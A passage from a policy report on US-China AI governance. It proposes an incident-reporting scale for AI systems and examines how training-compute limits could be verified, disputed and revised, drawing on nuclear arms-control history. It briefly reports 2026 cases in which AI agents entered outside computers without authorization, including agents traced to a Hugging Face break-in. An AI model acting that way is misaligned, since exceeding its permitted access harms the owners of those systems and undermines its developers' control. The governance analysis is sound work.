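The illustrative scale below combines these choices. No government has proposed it. It applies to covered systems, and each incident gets the highest level that fits.

| Level | What has happened | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system did something its operators had forbidden, but all the effects stayed inside a test environment | Include it in a summary every three months |
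| 2 | A system gained unauthorized access to an outside computer in the other party's territory, and the developer has stopped it | Written notice within 72 hours of discovery |
| 3 | The same, and it reached a government, hospital, financial, power or telecommunications network; or it affected three or more organisations through one cause; or someone was hurt; or the effects are continuing | Written notice within 24 hours of discovery, then daily updates until the effects end |
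| 4 | The developer cannot confirm that it can stop the system; or someone has copied a covered model's weights without permission; or a model has given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction; or a system has reached nuclear command or early-warning networks | Immediate notice and a telephone call; for nuclear networks, both leaders' offices as well |

To test the scale, assume that the computers in each 2026 case were in the other party's territory.

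| Case | One careful reading | Another careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's simulated runs | Level 1, because the targets were outside the model's assignment | No level, because the testers were looking for such behaviour |
| The same behaviour in a run connected to the live internet | Level 2, once the model enters an outside computer | Level 1, if it only probes the computer and fails to get in |
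| Hugging Face | Level 2, because the attack had ended a week before OpenAI traced it | Level 4, until OpenAI could account for all the agents |
| Medicare portal | Level 3, because it is a government system | Level 2, if a public portal is not part of a government "network" |
| Anthropic's tests | Level 3, because three organisations suffered from the same faulty testing | Three level 2 incidents, because three models were involved at different times |

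The disagreement about Hugging Face is the most serious because one reading requires a letter within three days and the other an immediate telephone call. The drafters could settle it by stating that a developer has confirmed control only when it has accounted for every running copy. OpenAI would then have had to treat the break-in as level 4 on 20 July and lower the level after a full count. Some immediate calls would turn out to be unnecessary, but missing a call about agents that are still active would be worse.

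For the Anthropic case, the text needs a time limit on what counts as one cause. The 30 days that Gomez and colleagues propose for technical causes might separate tests that began in April from later ones. EU rules for financial companies group related incidents over six months, which would keep all the tests together. For the Medicare question, a list of examples that includes "public websites that give access to personal records" would probably be enough.

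A live internet connection makes the test runs harder to classify because the test no longer has a physical boundary. The testers may have allowed the model to read public websites but not to log in to them, so officials would need the testers' written instructions to apply level 2. A developer who wrote vague instructions could later claim that nothing was forbidden, so the safer rule is to treat any access that the computer's owner did not permit as unauthorized.

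### Too many reports, too much information, or silence

The scale could easily produce more reports than anyone can read. If a laboratory ran the British test 1,000 times and found the same rate, it would have 292 level 1 events from one model. Level 1 therefore requires only a summary. A government could also send dozens of trivial level 2 notices to hide an important one. Separate levels help because the government would have to give the important notice too low a level to hide it among the others, and the receiver could later point to the false entry.

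Each notice also gives a rival information about the sender. A warning about an escaped agent shows what the model can do and how poorly its developer contained it. When the victim is likely to find the intrusion anyway, the sender loses little by reporting it. Hugging Face, for example, had disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But the other government may have no way of noticing a theft of model weights, so a sender that reported one would be admitting a security failure and revealing that a valuable file is in circulation. Governments would probably be most tempted to ignore the duty to report stolen weights, although a model in the hands of criminals could threaten both countries.

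An accidental break-in can be useful to the government that should report it. If an American company's agent accidentally entered a Chinese ministry's network, American intelligence officers might prefer to study what it found, or to use the same way in, before anyone told Beijing. A Chinese agency would face the same temptation. In either case, the intelligence service would want more time than the 24-hour limit allows, and officials in its own government would decide what to tell the other side.

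A voluntary channel carries no penalty for failing to report a known intrusion. A binding text could add one by barring a party that knew of an intrusion and did not report it from later calling it an accident. This would give both governments a reason to call early, since an early call is their best protection against being accused of a deliberate attack. But if an official failed to pass on a report, the other government might treat a real accident as hostile, so the rule should apply only when there is evidence that the responsible office knew of the intrusion.

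## Checking compliance, settling disputes and revising definitions

If one government accuses another of hiding an intrusion, the accused government will say it did not know about the intrusion, and the accuser will need evidence that it did. The other definitions also lead to disputes of fact, each requiring different evidence.

| Definition | What the parties may dispute | Evidence they could use now | Evidence that needs development |
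|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Whether a run exceeded the threshold | Chip registries, visits to data centres, power records | Proof of what the chips computed that does not expose the code |
| Tested capability | Whether the testers had the real model and got the best out of it | Joint tests with inspectors in the room | Proof from the chip that the tested and deployed models match; better tests |
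| Deployment status | Whether staff were using the model, and how much | Interviews, whistleblowers, customers' accounts | Usage logs that a rival can trust |
| Incident | Whether a system entered someone else's computer, and when its developer knew | The victim's logs; accounts from staff | Tamper-evident records of what agents did |

Inspectors can confirm an intrusion from the victim's logs, as in the hospital example, but they cannot tell from those logs when the developer found out. Scher and Thiergart suggest shared, anonymous channels for reporting incidents, which an engineer could use to reveal that a company knew earlier than it claimed. Inspectors also have to know where every running copy of a model is to establish its deployment status. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to do this is to keep the weights in a few guarded data centres and watch those closely.

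Most of the research so far concerns computing power.

### An agreement to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible agreement between the United States and China that is useful for testing these methods. Each government would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing on covered chips. Runs of any size would remain legal as long as the government declared them and allowed monitoring.

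National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site if it found signs of a breach. The two governments would agree in advance which breaches were significant and what the consequences would be.

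The agreement would give each side warning without restricting either. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks this could appeal to governments that expect the race to continue and doubt that a small lead would last. A government that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to join. Trump insisted after the September summit that the United States was at least a year ahead, which suggests that the United States might be the one to hesitate. The agreement would need help from other countries that host large numbers of chips.

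### Four ways to cheat, six ways to check

Baker and colleagues divide the verification problem according to how a government might cheat. Under Daley's agreement, it could:

- declare a run but describe it falsely, for instance by reporting a tenth of the computing it used;
- describe a run honestly even though it breaks a rule, and hope that nobody notices;
- carry out an undeclared run in a declared data centre;
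- build a data centre that it never declares.

A government that cheats rationally will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch the first three methods 90 percent of the time but find a hidden data centre only 20 percent of the time, they have roughly a 20 percent chance of catching the cheating, and better meters in the declared buildings will not raise that chance. The estimate is rough because a government could also combine several small violations.

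Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification, each a set of methods that could in principle cover all four kinds of cheating by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs a record of the code and data it ran | Some chips have such features, but a government could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | In need of development; the strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
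| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | In need of development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff see some of their employer's declarations and can report false ones | Available |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | Available |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

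The chip features would reveal the most, but their security record is poor. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. A hardware flaw usually lasts for the life of the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid that expense. To check a declared training run, the developer saves snapshots of the model as it trains. Inspectors pick a random stretch between two consecutive snapshots, rerun the training from the first and check whether the result roughly matches the second. The meters show whether the chips used more power than the declared work needed. But these measurements have margins of error. If the error at a site with 100,000 chips were 5 percent, an operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days at the speed assumed earlier.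 This layer therefore suits a high threshold better than a low one.

The last three layers depend on people, and large projects involve many. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Suppose each person who knew about a violation had a 2 percent chance of revealing it. Exposure would be almost certain if 287 people knew, but the chance would be only 18 percent if the secret were kept to a carefully chosen team of ten. Baker and colleagues warn that projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. A small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so those two layers are not fully independent.

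### What inspectors could do now

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long various methods would take to prepare. The methods with shorter estimates mostly involve physical access, and those with longer estimates mostly involve trustworthy hardware.

| Method | Estimated preparation |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Under a year |
| Inspectors who count chips in declared data centres | Under a year |
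| Limits on the connections between groups of chips | Under a year |
| Proof that the tested model is the deployed one | 1 to 4 years |
| Repeating parts of a declared run | 1 to 5 years |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years |
| Tamper-proof processors that monitor chips | 2 to 5 years |

The estimates are rough and assume that someone does the work, so the later methods will not necessarily be ready after two years.

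One recommendation is to track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding hidden buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. However, millions of chips are already in use, and nobody has a complete list of where they are.

Inspectors could check the connection limits without reading any code. The limits would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes over a link of one gigabit per second. Ten thousand exchanges would take about six months. An answer of 1,000 words is only a few kilobytes, so the chips could still serve customers. The limits might hamper a service that produces video,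 and they could fail if researchers learned to train models with far less communication.

### A data centre that neither side controls

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that governments could not reliably verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. It rated a system for detecting and responding to emergencies in computing as "maybe" after five years. It predicted only limited progress on verifying rules about AI weapons, which fits the difficulty of checking the port battery in the example of human control.

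Their main proposal uses the same kind of fingerprint that can identify a file of model weights. While a developer's chips run, the system produces fingerprints of the code and data. The developer later brings the actual code and data to a neutral data centre that both governments have inspected and jointly guard. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the result. This keeps the developer's model secret and lets the inspectors withhold their test questions.

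The parties could produce the fingerprints either with security features that some AI chips already have or with new network equipment that would record fingerprints of all the traffic. If they used both, a flaw in a chip would not defeat the whole system.

Harack and colleagues assume that a cheat can spread training across small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules must cover even secret military uses. These assumptions make verification harder, so their optimism is more persuasive. But they suggest that developers could build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months, whereas Baker and colleagues expect the strongest network taps to need redesigned hardware and possibly millions of units. The slower estimate seems safer for a treaty. The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because Miles Brundage worked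 on both the Harack and Baker studies, and Aaron Scher worked on the Oxford study as well as his own.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

Even an unreliable check can be useful if inspectors repeat it. If a check has a 30 percent chance of catching a continuing breach, the chance that it misses four times in a row is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so four rounds have a 76 percent chance of catching the breach.

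This assumes that the rounds are independent. If a government fools every round with the same trick, the chance may stay close to 30 percent. It also assumes that the breach lasts long enough. A cluster of 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, between two quarterly checks. Weekly checks would give inspectors about four chances during the run.

But repeated checks also produce false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, 200 honest sites produce four false alarms a round, or 16 a year with quarterly checks and 208 with weekly ones. If exactly one of the 200 sites is cheating, only about 7 percent of the alarms are genuine.

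The parties could wait for a site to trigger two alarms before asking to visit it. Over four rounds, with one cheat among the 200 sites, the results would be:

| When inspectors ask to visit | Chance of visiting the cheat | Honest sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| After one alarm | 76% | About 15 |
| After two alarms | 35% | 0 or 1 |

A government that worries most about spying would prefer the second rule, and one that worries most about cheating would prefer the first.

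### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

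Suppose that 70 tremors a year looked suspicious and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who visited three of the 70 sites at random would have a 20 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits would raise the chance to 42 percent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But seismologists could not say whether 20 or 42 percent was enough, because that depended on how much risk each government would accept and how much it feared spies. The negotiations failed, and the treaty the governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

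Following the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, Daley argues that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement, although technical evidence limits which answers are reasonable. In the test-ban debates, for example, the two sides disagreed about a real method of evasion, which was to set off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that made this easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work.

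When the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988, Paul Nitze offered a more practical standard: verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Someone must still decide what is significant. The IAEA did so for nuclear material by naming a quantity and a detection time. Daley's agreement could set a similar target, such as a 75 percent chance of detecting any undeclared run of ten times the threshold within 30 days. These figures are illustrative, but once the parties had agreed on a target, an engineer could design a system to meet it. A critic who wanted 95 percent would have to argue for changing the target rather than simply call the system inadequate.

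### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley mainly argues that secrecy and doubt reinforce each other. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the chips were. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for military work. The country therefore restricts what it shares, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and security officials on the other side cite that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires still more access.

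The physical nature of the technology affects how hard it is to check compliance. Missile silos have few other uses, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and an inspector may learn trade secrets unrelated to the treaty. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo but has nearly as many uses as a fermenter.

Better analysis can expose more confidential information in the records used to check compliance. An AI system that detects a suspicious pattern in power records might also work out a laboratory's schedule from them. Future systems could learn more from the same records, so a government may refuse to share data that now seems harmless.

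This describes 1963 well, but governments have since escaped the trap. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, 25 years after refusing to allow seven visits a year. The inspectors' instruments had improved, but Soviet policy had changed more, under Mikhail Gorbachev. Daley claims only that his remedies could slow the cycle, not that they can replace such a change in policy.

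His first remedy is to design each monitoring channel to show whether a country is complying and reveal as little else as possible. Engineers would test what someone could learn by asking many questions or combining the answers with other data. The inspected country could audit what the monitors collected and kept. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, while DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about five trillion bits, so nobody could steal a model through a few such answers. But Baker and colleagues caution that some kilobytes of output might be enough to leak an algorithm.

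Daley would also have experts test claims that a government could evade the system. They would agree on the assumptions beforehand, disclose their funding and have others repeat the work. In sensitive cases, a panel that both sides trusted would publish its conclusions and the range of uncertainty but keep the methods of evasion secret. This could have helped in the argument over cavities, although finding people whom both Washington and Beijing trust may be as hard as the science.

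He wants this testing to begin before negotiators commit to positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods that the nuclear test ban later adopted. AI changes too fast for that, so he proposes short testing cycles that could start with separate national or unofficial exercises. Monitoring would also have to work during training and lead quickly to a challenge. If inspectors discover a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to warn the other government.

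### After an unclear result

Since most alarms in the example above are false, the parties need something to do between ignoring one and declaring a breach. Baker and colleagues set out a series of steps. The verifier could:

1. ask for an explanation;
2. examine the site or the staff concerned more closely;
3. request more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows;
4. demand that some or all of the country's AI clusters stop while the investigation continues;
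5. support a partial penalty.

A temporary increase in power use might need only the first step. An operator who could not explain the increase would face the second, and refusing to cooperate could count as a breach of procedure. The fourth step can stop a suspected run before it finishes, but it also stops legitimate services, so it would need strong evidence. A partial penalty is harder to justify. If the parties imposed one after every alarm, and only 7 percent of alarms were genuine, they would be wrong about 13 times out of 14.

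They must also decide who makes the demands. Baker and colleagues think a country may trust a third party more than a rival, but a new international body would take time to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a large state. As a compromise, they suggest a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

### Commissions that cannot outvote anyone

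Some disputes are about the meaning of a term, which sensors can't settle. For example, the parties may agree that a model entered a public health website but disagree about whether that is a "government network". Baker and colleagues cite earlier research that recommends a permanent consultative commission whose purpose is "entirely on the side of preserving agreements and building confidence".

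The Standing Consultative Commission of the SALT period met in private at least twice a year. Each government sent a commissioner, and no neutral chairman presided. Besides the disputes over bunkers and Kamchatka, the commission dealt with practical details the treaties had left open, such as the procedures for dismantling old launchers, which it completed in 1974. Because the meetings were private, officials could change their positions without public embarrassment, but suspicious legislators could not see how a dispute had ended.

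New START's commission could also change the treaty's technical protocol without a new ratification, if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. This was quick when both sides agreed, but disputed questions could stay open for years. In 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had properly converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers, and the dispute was still unresolved when relations collapsed. In November 2022 Russia postponed a commission meeting in Cairo on how to resume inspections, days before it was due to begin.

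Neither government gives up any power by joining such a commission, but either can prevent a decision. An AI agreement should therefore specify what applies until the commission decides. The rule suggested earlier for incidents, that the higher alert level stands until both sides agree on a lower one, would do this. The commission could also keep a shared list of its decisions. If it decided that a health website was a government network, officials in both countries would apply that decision the next time the question arose, and the definition would become more precise without an amendment.

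### Changing the numbers

A commission that needs unanimous agreement is a poor way to update a computing threshold, which goes out of date as algorithms improve. Other laws and treaties make changes easier by limiting what each party can block.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets parties change its lists by a simplified procedure. The executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it supports the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved, and it normally takes effect 180 days after the parties receive notice of the approval. The process can take about a year. If a party objects, the full conference decides, and it can do so by a two-thirds majority if there is no consensus.

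The parties first added chemicals to the lists after the Salisbury poisonings. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions in October 2018, Russia made its own proposal, and the conference adopted two decisions by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls about sixfold in 20 months. The delay mattered less for the nerve agents because the general ban already covered them.

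The EU can move faster. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. A single member state cannot block the change, which the member states accepted when they gave the Commission this power. Even so, in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update.

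| Procedure | Speed | What a party gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Consultative commission | Days or years, depending on both governments | Nothing; each keeps a veto |
| Changes to the chemical lists | About a year without objections; 20 months in the first case | A country that stays silent is bound, and one that objects can lose a vote |
| EU delegated act | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it | One country cannot block it |
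| Emergency change in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Immediate | Control for thirty days; after that the United States and China must both agree |
| Schedule written into the agreement | Automatic | The power to stop a later change alone |

An agreement between two states cannot use majority votes, because a majority of two requires both. The draft agreement lets an outside official decide in emergencies. This is fast, but either government would find it hard to let that person restrict its military computing, even for a month. Another proposal recommends that an expert panel revise the limits. Governments would have the same difficulty accepting the panel's decisions if they were binding, and otherwise the panel could only give advice.

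The falling schedule described earlier seems the best choice for the computing threshold, because a government that wanted to stop the fall would need the other's consent. A joint review every two years could correct the rate if the parties chose the wrong one. Proposed changes to smaller technical terms, such as the number of tokens in a capability test, could take effect unless one side objected within 60 days. Each government would keep its veto but would have to use it openly, and a ministry could not delay a change by failing to answer.

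The central promise and any ban should still require formal consent, even though that is slow. The Senate never voted on the 1997 missile-defence agreements, and senators would probably resist a committee that could ban a new class of American models without their approval.

Under any revision procedure, the text must specify how a threshold change affects training runs already under way. If the new threshold applied immediately, a developer could be in breach days after starting a legal run. If it never applied to existing runs, companies would start large runs just before each change and keep them going. The old threshold could instead remain valid for 60 days, about twice as long as 100,000 chips need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.
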